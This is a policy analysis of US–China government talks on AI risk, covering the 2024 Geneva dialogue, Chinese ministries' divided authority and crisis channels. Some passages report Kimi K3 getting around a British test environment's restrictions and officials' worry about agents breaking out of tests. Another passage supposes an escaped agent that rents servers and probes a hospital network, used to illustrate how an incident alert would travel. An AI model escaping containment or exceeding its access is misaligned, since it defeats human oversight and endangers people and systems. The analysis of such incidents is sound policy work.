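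Experts who agree in general do not always agree on the details. In March 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua published a collection on terrorists and criminals misusing AI, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Such misuse is among the least controversial subjects the two countries could discuss, but one chapter is about differences in how people perceive the risk.

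Sceptics reply that these texts bind no one. The scientists speak only for themselves, and Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese framework is not a binding regulation. They also find that China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. If binding rules are the best evidence of a government's priorities, Beijing's main concern as of 2025 was what chatbots tell Chinese citizens.

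The framework is hard to dismiss altogether because it appears to be written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 releases it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and the first version led to technical standards within months. These features make it more believable as a statement of concern but less useful as an offer to Washington. Sheehan and Singer infer that it probably reflects what Chinese experts really think, though they add that it does not lay the groundwork for an international agreement.

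Chinese officials' concern about loss of control has begun to move beyond advisory texts. In May 2026 three Chinese government departments identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In their policy, they call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and state that users should keep the final decision. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

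In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reported. China's enforcement may lag behind its AI safety policy. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technology centre, told state media that China still lacked regular professional tests of safety guardrails and tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

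On paper, Beijing has moved towards the concerns in Biden's order, but much of that movement came after Washington had revoked it. The criticism that China's texts bind no one also applies to the United States, whose current federal framework for advanced models is voluntary. If China completes its mandatory standard, Beijing could offer to apply it in return for an equivalent American rule on agents. Deciding whether to write one would be difficult for an administration that regards most such rules as a burden on American companies.

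## How the two delegations negotiate: the Geneva talks of May 2024

The American and Chinese governments can recognise the same danger and still fail to agree on a text. Some participants and analysts think this happens because the Americans come to discuss particular risks while the Chinese come to settle the political terms of the relationship. If they are right, better preparation could produce some of the missing commitments. The main evidence comes from the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

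### Two agendas for one meeting

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping asked for the talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. On 13 May 2024 both governments announced the Geneva session but described its subject differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the two sides would discuss how they understood and dealt with "the risks of advanced AI systems". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left China free to raise any other subject.

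Before the Geneva talks, American officials refused to bargain over technology restrictions, the issue Beijing cared about most. They told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). They also said they were not looking for deliverables or a joint statement. In Geneva the Chinese side still pressed for looser limits on technology transfers and proposed joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

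This may explain why accounts differ on how well the talks were prepared. China-US Focus says the session followed months of preparation. But in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China center, called the dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the likely results. The accounts could both be right, since officials can spend months arranging a meeting without agreeing on its purpose.

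### Who came and what they raised

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included other officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

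According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The lists of agencies only partly support this account. A regional diplomat led for China and technology officials led for the United States, but four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy at home, and the internet regulator helps oversee China's public chatbots. Neither government published a full list of names, so it is unclear whether the ministries sent engineers or staff from their international offices. The US Commerce Department housed the new AI Safety Institute and wrote the export controls, so it had expertise on what each side wanted to discuss.

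The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives the fullest account of the discussion, citing four people who attended. The Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found his counterparts professional and courteous, but thought they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and followed their "standard diplomatic playbook".

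Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two reasons for the Chinese response. He told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally treats any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, was coming, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted China's professed lack of interest in such systems. He said China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, rather than by choice.

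China's own documents partly support Remler. TC260's first framework, published four months after Geneva, listed loss of control as a risk, so some Chinese experts were taking the danger seriously when the delegation called it academic. Either the diplomats did not speak for those experts, or they played the danger down because they had come to talk about chips.

### The two readouts compared

The governments published separate summaries. The American one was a second White House statement, issued on 15 May. The Chinese one came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and Geopolitechs reproduced it with a translation.

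| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI risk and safety" | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Leaders named | Chhabra and Center only | Yang, Center and Chhabra |
| Good AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| Development | AI should help developed and developing countries | AI should empower economic and social development |
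| World rules | Keep building global consensus | The United Nations should lead; China wants a widely accepted framework |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What follows | Keep lines of communication open | Keep carrying out the two presidents' consensus |

Both governments wanted safe AI and recognised that it brings benefits as well as risks. Their readouts express this in similar language, which diplomats could probably have combined easily into a joint paragraph. The readouts differ most in their complaints, as each includes its own government's accusation and leaves out the other's. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) describes the same tension between the two summaries.

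In the English translation, the delegations discussed other issues of "mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase, *gezi guanqie* (各自关切), refers to what concerns each side separately. Beijing claimed the right to raise its concern about export controls, without claiming that Washington shared it.

Neither readout included a date for another meeting or any assigned tasks. The delegations may have achieved slightly more in private. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, a commentary favourable to such talks, says the delegations identified critical areas of risk that needed further work, though it concedes that the meeting produced no significant results.

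### Why there was no second round under Biden

When Sullivan met Wang Yi in August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold a second AI round "at an appropriate time" and planned a video call between regional military commanders, according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the AI delegations did not meet again before Biden left office in January 2025.

Neither government appears to have explained this publicly. The American election was ten weeks away, which gave Beijing reason to wait for the winner. The officials involved were also negotiating on AI and nuclear weapons, and those talks ended with the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima that November. The phrase "appropriate time" also set no date, so either government could put the matter off without breaking its word.

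The later gap is easier to explain. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

### Principles first or practical steps first

American proposals for these talks tend to start with small steps. Three weeks before the Geneva meeting, an article in The Diplomat (2024) recommended sharing standards for testing AI and leaving out security questions so that both sides could speak more freely. Two years later, Singer similarly proposed that the governments compare ways of organising red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault.

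Chinese officials more often want to settle the political terms first. *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999), by the former American diplomat Richard Solomon, covers political talks between the two countries from the late 1960s to the 1980s. Solomon found that Chinese negotiators sought early agreement on general principles, cultivated officials they regarded as friends, and later used the agreed principles to criticise the other side's conduct. China's Commerce Ministry similarly invoked the presidents' "important consensus" against the American chip rules of November 2026.

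Beijing prefers this order because a narrow technical rule that looks harmless between friendly countries looks dangerous if the other side wants to hold you back. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published the day after the meeting, Chinese experts said their country was open to cooperation but that American "hegemony" undermined it. The concern remained in 2026. An account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In July, Xi had likewise opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

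China-US Focus argues that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a stronger role partly to keep American companies and officials from dominating the rules, and partly to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. Washington has worked more through the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

Suppose the Americans propose that both countries test whether new models can help people make biological weapons. The Chinese delegation replies that it will gladly discuss this once both sides have declared that neither will use AI safety to block the other's development. Beijing considers that declaration a basic assurance, but an American lawyer strikes it out because China could quote it against every future export control. The delegations then go home without having discussed the tests, although neither objected to them.

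This contrast is a generalisation, and Geneva fits it imperfectly. The American readout contains many principles, and one American official hoped to explore whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Chinese made the most concrete requests on record, which were for fewer restrictions and joint research. Solomon's cases come from the Cold War, when a handful of leaders ran Chinese diplomacy, and he studied them mainly through American records. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking was fairly specific, so principles do not always have to come first.

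### Linkage: talks that depend on something else

Linkage means making progress on one subject depend on concessions or conduct in another. At Geneva, this was a possible exchange that Singer calls "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. He says Washington rejected the idea in 2024 and should do so again.

Governments also use linkage as a penalty, closing one set of talks because of an offence elsewhere. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days later Beijing cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on crime, drugs and migration. Godek and Elmgren propose the maritime meetings as a model for an AI forum. The military channels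 stayed largely shut until the Woodside summit, fifteen months later.

Beijing believes that other cooperation depends on respect for its position on Taiwan. It regards Taiwan as part of China and holds that the United States accepted limits on official contact with the island when the two countries established relations. The Foreign Ministry said Pelosi had visited Taiwan despite repeated warnings and had violated China's sovereignty. By that reasoning, continuing the military talks would have treated the offence as normal. American officials disagreed because they thought military channels were most useful when tensions were high.

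The second case, nuclear arms control, was closer to AI. The two governments had held talks in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that China had suspended discussion of another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan over Beijing's objections. The ministry said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere and that the United States had to respect China's core interests for talks to continue. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing arms control talks while other disputes remained.

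Six weeks after suspending the nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, China agreed to a second round of AI talks. In November it accepted the Lima understanding, even though Washington had approved another large arms package for Taiwan in October. China seems to have decided case by case which talks it could stop without much harm to its own interests.

Even occasional suspension is a serious problem for a channel meant to handle incidents. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said at the time that the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for dialogue. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts the failed call in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and fears that an AI hotline could go unused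 in the same way.

The United States uses linkage too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing over the same balloon. In 1993 Bill Clinton made China's normal trading terms depend on progress on human rights, then dropped the condition a year later. American officials said in 2024 that technology controls were not up for negotiation, but after trade talks in 2025 the Commerce Department suspended one of them for a year. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the controls are negotiable, but that Washington would rather trade them for something other than AI safety.

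### Poor method or lack of interest

Hass recommends diplomatic groundwork so that both sides agree on the agenda before they meet. The joint statement reached in Lima offers some support for this. According to Mint, officials worked for more than a year on one question, keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and got the statement despite Chinese suspicion and Russian opposition to similar language elsewhere. But the statement didn't require either country to give up anything in the AI race, so the subject may have mattered as much as the preparation.

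Better preparation for the Geneva talks would have revealed the conflict over chips earlier but not resolved it. The Chinese would have learned that the Americans would not negotiate over export controls, and the Americans would have learned that the Chinese wanted to discuss little else. The two sides might then have settled on a shorter agenda and a date for a second meeting. They would still have been unlikely to agree to a limit, because the Americans had said they were not seeking even a joint statement.

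How a delegation negotiates can also be evidence of how much its government cares. Beijing could have put engineers in the lead if it had been worried about runaway AI in May 2024, and Washington could have offered something in return for Chinese restraint if it had wanted it badly enough. A Project Syndicate commentary accused both governments of paying "lip service to dialogue" because they wanted other countries to see them talking. Kimmel likewise notes that either side may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or stalling binding rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that official interest in a channel revived in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. A new sense of danger renewed their interest, rather than a change in how they negotiated.

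Lack of interest therefore explains the absence of a limit better than negotiating method does. Method is a more plausible explanation for the failure to take easy steps that both governments had reason to want, such as comparing notes on how terrorists might misuse a model. Neither side would have had to give up chips or slow its labs, yet nobody left Geneva with the job of arranging it. Still, experienced negotiators are doubtful even about talks on terrorist misuse. Kimmel asked people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software.

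## Who can negotiate on AI for China

Nobody left Geneva with the job of arranging those exchanges, perhaps because nobody on the Chinese side had the power to carry them out. An AI agreement would require the authority to judge what a model can do, give orders to the company that built it, decide which secrets foreigners may learn, and control whatever Beijing offers in return. No Chinese ministry can do all of this, so a negotiator from any one ministry can promise only part of an agreement.

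Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the people who can give orders. It still regards distrust and rivalry as fundamental, but argues that divided authority explains why talks can stall even when both leaders want them to succeed.

### Why ministries can block one another

Political scientists call this feature of Chinese government "fragmented authoritarianism". Brødsgaard traces the idea to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, which described a state that combined a strong ruling party with forces pulling it apart.

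Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, locate the fragmentation "below the very peak" of the system. Chinese organisations each have a rank as well as a field of work. A project that crosses several fields often needs the agreement of bodies that cannot give one another orders. Each body has a veto in practice, so officials bargain until all the bodies accept the result.

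Suppose Beijing wanted Chinese AI companies to report dangerous accidents so that it could warn Washington. The internet regulator might write the rule, the industry ministry might set the technical standard, the police might enforce it and the Foreign Ministry might pass on the warnings. If any of the four can block the plan, Washington will receive only the information that all four agree to share.

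Lieberthal and Lampton were careful about how far the model applied. Their evidence came mostly from economic agencies in the 1980s, because foreign scholars had little access to the security services and no regular access to ministers or anyone above them. They did not think the top leaders were powerless, and they found officials from different ministries cooperating on shared projects. Advanced AI heavily involves the security services, so applying the model to it is reasonable but unproven.

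### What the civilian bodies control

The table covers the main civilian bodies but not the armed forces, which have a separate chain of command. The powers listed are from Asia Society's account, and what each body could promise is inferred from those powers.

| Body | What it controls | What it could promise the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Relations with the United States | Meetings, shared principles and the wording of statements |
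| Foreign Ministry, Department of Arms Control | Arms control diplomacy, including some AI issues | A position on military AI, if the armed forces agree |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, data security, rules on algorithms, registration of AI services | Safety tests before a service opens to the public; perhaps incident reports from companies |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Shared standards for models and agents |
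| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Joint research |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Economic planning, investment, AI data centres | Information about large data centres, or limits on them |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the security of company networks | An investigation into an escaped agent |
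| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Restraint in its own use of AI, which outsiders could hardly check |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and trade measures | Trade concessions |
| Communist Party commissions on cyberspace, science and technology, national security and foreign affairs | Coordination of the ministries in each field | Joint action by several ministries |

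The Foreign Ministry usually represents China in international talks on AI. According to Asia Society, it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage the industry, and it relies heavily on outside experts. At the Geneva talks, the ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, which placed AI among Beijing's many disputes with Washington. Diplomats from the arms control department would have been more likely to treat AI as a dangerous technology, but they would have had no more power over Chinese labs.

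The Cyberspace Administration comes closest to being an AI regulator. It registers generative AI services and runs the *anquan* assessments that developers of large language models have to pass. It is the office best placed to enforce a safety agreement, but it also polices what chatbots say about the Party, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

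Party commissions can settle disputes between ministries, but China's senior leaders also divide responsibility for AI among themselves. According to Asia Society, Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the commissions for cyberspace and national security. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, manages industry, including much of the country's computing infrastructure. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the AI dialogue, is responsible for finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States.

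If He Lifeng wanted to offer Washington a cap on the computing power used to train AI models, officials under Zhang and Ding would have to count the chips and data centres, and the regulator under Cai would have to check the models. Cai and Ding sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, and outrank He Lifeng. He Lifeng could safely make the offer only after Cai and Ding, or Xi, had approved it.

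### Why China has no exact counterpart to CAISI

An American official looking for Chinese experts on model testing might start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched around an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It claims the role of "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with research institutions abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* The summit's official list of side events labelled it the Chinese equivalent of an AI Safety Institute, the name that the US government's CAISI had at the time.

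The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) bears only a limited resemblance to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a government office whose staff test models, including those of leading American labs that have agreed to take part. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the network did not test models itself and showed few signs of taking on safety work inside China. Its leaders credibly claimed to have the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. The network lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua.

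The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association describes it better than the English one. It translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and does not suggest a new agency. Singer and his co-authors argue that a network let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. They also suspect that Beijing backed it mainly to join international discussions. One member, a centre for industrial development, has little connection to AI and may have been included to balance the safety researchers.

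Several members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it helps users make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work sometimes unclear. The people involved are well connected and include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. American testers could learn much from such a group, but its members cannot order a company to hand over a model or report an accident. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that the network faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

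CAISI cannot block the release of a model either, so the two bodies could share a lot of expertise at a meeting but would have little power to act on it. Washington's decision to put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist in 2025 makes such a meeting more awkward. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of member institutions with more authority. American officials would then know whom to call about a test, even if they still had to go elsewhere for a decision.

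### From the Foreign Ministry to the trade team

The Foreign Ministry led for China at the Geneva talks in 2024. It was still announcing plans for AI dialogue after the Beijing summit of May 2026 (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*), but by September the Commerce Ministry had taken over the announcements. On 24 September its spokesperson, He Yadong, said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of economic talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Four days later the ministry confirmed that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue and counted the agreement on AI among the results of that round (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

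On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the competent Chinese authorities, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Together with the Commerce Ministry's announcements, her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry no longer controlled the schedule, though it is weak evidence by itself because spokespeople often deflect questions about dates.

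China's diplomats still speak about the principles. On 28 September Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November Wang Yi, who heads both the Foreign Ministry and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission, urged American visitors to support more cooperation on AI (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)). The officials who speak to an American delegation about global governance may therefore not be the ones who arrange its meetings.

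The change gave the talks a much more senior leader. Yang Tao, who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, headed one department of the Foreign Ministry, while He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo. Asia Society says He Lifeng's network retains influence inside the planning commission, which matters for data centres and chips. The trade teams also meet often, so officials can raise AI without negotiating a separate invitation. If Beijing and Washington ever decide to exchange concessions on chips for commitments on AI safety, the negotiators will already be discussing tariffs and export controls.

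The drawback is less technical knowledge, because neither He Lifeng's other duties nor the Commerce Ministry's involve testing models. Negotiators also have to divide their attention between AI and other issues. Xinhua's report on the 20 September talks in New York, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined, had one sentence on AI, at the end. The Commerce Ministry's later summary, reported by HK01, listed AI alongside coal, farm products, passenger flights and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way.

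Under the same set of agreements, the two governments planned a working group on agriculture that China's Commerce Ministry and the Office of the US Trade Representative would lead jointly, with regulators from both countries taking part. For AI, the summary named only the vice premier and the Treasury secretary, and no regulator or testing body. Officials know how to design a fuller arrangement, but they had not announced one for AI.

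AI talks held through a trade channel are also exposed to trade disputes. HK01 reported that the two sides had extended their truce on tariffs and other restrictions only to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the two men responsible for AI safety would also be leading the trade dispute.

The vice premier can fill some of the technical gap by bringing experts. UDN reported that the teams had discussed the agenda and participants for the session planned for 27 November over several rounds. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a respected researcher who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If he attended, the delegation would have someone who could follow a technical argument, though he would need an official with him to act on it.

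### How an alert might reach Washington

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes, rents servers in the United States and starts probing an American hospital's network. Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the talks. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, so the route below is an illustration based on what each body controls. The real route may be shorter.

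1. Engineer to management. An engineer notices strange traffic at two in the morning. The managers have to decide whether the agent has really escaped, and whether to report a failure that could get the company into trouble.
2. Company to regulator. The managers call the Cyberspace Administration, perhaps through CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. They could also call emergency teams linked to the industry or public security ministries, and each team might assume that another is in charge.
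3. Regulator to technical experts. Somebody has to establish what the agent can do. The regulator may need an outside laboratory, which will want the company's records and possibly the model itself.
4. Experts and regulator to the Party leadership. The assessment goes up through the cyberspace commission to Cai Qi. State security officials will probably want a say, because a warning would reveal a Chinese company's mistake and some of its methods.
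5. Party leadership to the trade team. He Lifeng's staff receive a technical warning and have to turn it into a message that the Americans can use. The Foreign Ministry may ask to check the wording.
6. Trade team to the US Treasury. An official on Bessent's staff takes the call and then has to find someone who can protect the hospital.

The warning changes hands six times before an American official hears it, so the chain can be unreliable even if each office is fairly reliable. The following figures are invented for illustration. If each handover takes two hours, the agent has had twelve hours inside the hospital's network by the time the official hears. If each handover has an independent 90 per cent chance of going through without serious delay, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

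Suppose that both governments allow a duty officer at the Cyberspace Administration to call an American counterpart directly. The warning is passed on three times, from engineer to management, from management to regulator, and from regulator to the American. On the same assumptions, this takes six hours and the warning has about a 73 per cent chance of arriving promptly. The officer could send just a short notice and leave the technical assessment for later. Beijing would have to trust a fairly junior official to speak to a rival government before the leadership had approved the message.

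Asia Society expects the regulator's assessments of AI threats to reach the leadership quickly because Cai oversees the cyberspace system and is close to Xi. They may take longer to get from the leadership to the trade team, which had no role in the earlier steps.

### Whether Xi's authority makes the ministries less important

Xi has concentrated so much power that his wishes may matter more than the boundaries between ministries. The original theory allows for this because it places the fragmentation below the top leadership. Lieberthal and Lampton also thought that officials in the 1980s argued harder for their own plans because leaders had cut back on purges and demotions. Under Xi, purges have reached even the armed forces, so officials have more reason to obey. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policy-making under Xi has departed from the older model.

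The AI talks offer some support for this reply. Responsibility moved from the Foreign Ministry to the trade team within about four months, and if any ministry objected, it did not stop the move. By Bessent's account, the two presidents themselves reached the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which no trade official could have offered on his own authority. Xi said at that meeting that communication between the two countries' teams "should also keep pace" (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)), so a Chinese official who held up the dialogue afterward would be taking a risk.

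Xi's authority can't give a trade official the expertise to judge an AI model, and he won't always be available when an alert arrives. Officials who fear punishment for bad news may also delay a warning to check it again before sending it up. Asia Society describes the Chinese system for governing AI as "fragmented by design", with Xi balancing responsibilities among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. If that is right, his personal control is one cause of the divided authority, and he would have to give up some of that control to create a single powerful AI office.

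The division of powers among ministries therefore explains the unfinished incident channel better than it explains the lack of a limit on AI. To set up the channel, somebody must choose the staff, the threshold for a warning and the route it takes, and ministries with overlapping powers would struggle to agree on these details. A limit would need Xi's approval whichever ministry handled the talks. If he had wanted one badly, he could have told a single body to prepare it, but two years after the Geneva talks, Asia Society found that Beijing still had not clearly empowered any body to evaluate the risks from advanced AI.

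## Military AI and the limited role of China's armed forces in the talks

Even a single powerful AI office in Beijing would have no authority over the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state and takes orders from the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The premier, vice premiers and ministers cannot command it. He Lifeng, who leads the AI dialogue for China, might be able to promise that Chinese companies will report accidents, but he would need Xi's approval to promise anything about China's military drones.

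China's defence ministry mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces. Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, did not get the seat on the Central Military Commission that his predecessors had held. His lack of a seat caused a dispute in 2025, when Washington proposed talks between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and a Chinese counterpart. China considered Dong the right person, while the Americans wanted Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, according to a Mail.ru summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. Beijing also objected to a speech in which Hegseth had called the Chinese threat real and possibly imminent.

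The Americans had good reason to want Zhang, who could influence what the PLA did. But in January 2026 the defence ministry announced that he was under investigation, together with the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. The Party had expelled the commission's other vice chairman, He Weidong, three months earlier. Apart from Xi, the commission's only remaining member was Zhang Shengmin, whose job was to enforce discipline.

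The purges make it harder for American officers to find someone they know and can rely on. They may also make Chinese officers more cautious, although they already had little freedom to speak. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute said in Semafor's *US and China defense chiefs discuss fraught issues in rare meeting* (2024) that officials in Beijing must approve everything the PLA says to foreigners, whatever the speaker's rank. But Xi now has fewer powerful generals who could resist an agreement he wanted, so the purges probably damage routine contact and crisis calls more than any promise Xi makes himself.

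### Military channels and the call nobody took

The US and Chinese armed forces talk more than the civilian AI talks would suggest. Their officers held maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Global Times reported that they reviewed how well both sides were following agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

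Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada in late August. Yang leads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations towards Taiwan and Japan. UDN reported that it was the first contact at that level in two years. Yang had taken command the previous December, after the Communist Party expelled his predecessor.

These channels have produced more specific commitments than the AI dialogue has. In 2014 the two militaries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. In 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air. The first memorandum reaches notification, the third of five steps on the scale of commitments. The civilian AI talks have only begun to approach that step. But the two sides have disputed compliance. In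 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, while Beijing blamed the American patrols near its coast.

A crisis call is harder to arrange than a scheduled meeting. According to AP's *‘It just rang’*, senior Chinese officers often refuse to come to the phone, as they did when Lloyd Austin called on 4 February 2023 after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and sometimes nobody picks up. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen the hotline that Beijing had suspended over Taiwan, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

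Former American defence officials told AP that the two countries' leaders value hotlines differently. American officers see a hotline as a way to keep an accident from becoming a war. Chinese strategists have often objected that a dependable hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so rewards behaviour they want to stop. The approval system is another likely cause of silence, because Chinese officers cannot speak without instructions from Beijing. A new phone line would not remove the strategists' objection or the need for approval.

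The planned memorandum on crisis communication could help if it named officers who may speak without waiting for approval. But China did not say in its September announcement whether the memorandum would create a hotline, set procedures for existing lines or define which events require a call. The White House left the memorandum out of its list of summit results. In mid-November the two sides were still negotiating. UDN relayed a South China Morning Post report that part of the delay was on the American side. Three sources said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover, and one of them thought Beijing wanted to finish it. A Chinese analyst complained that the existing working group was too junior, and that other channels could handle a near-collision between aircraft but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

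If an uncrewed Chinese aircraft flew straight at an American destroyer, the captain would need to know whether a person had ordered it to do so. The AI incident channel leads to the two governments' economic officials, who would have to ask the PLA. The naval channel leads to officers who might know, but its existing procedures cover ships and aircraft, not software failures. Neither government has said publicly which channel the captain's superiors should use. They could settle this in the memorandum or in the rules for the AI channel, but only if the people drafting the two documents talk to each other.

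### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on the only sentence about military AI that both governments have put in writing. According to the White House, they agreed on the importance of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊* (2026) still described both points in nearly the same words.

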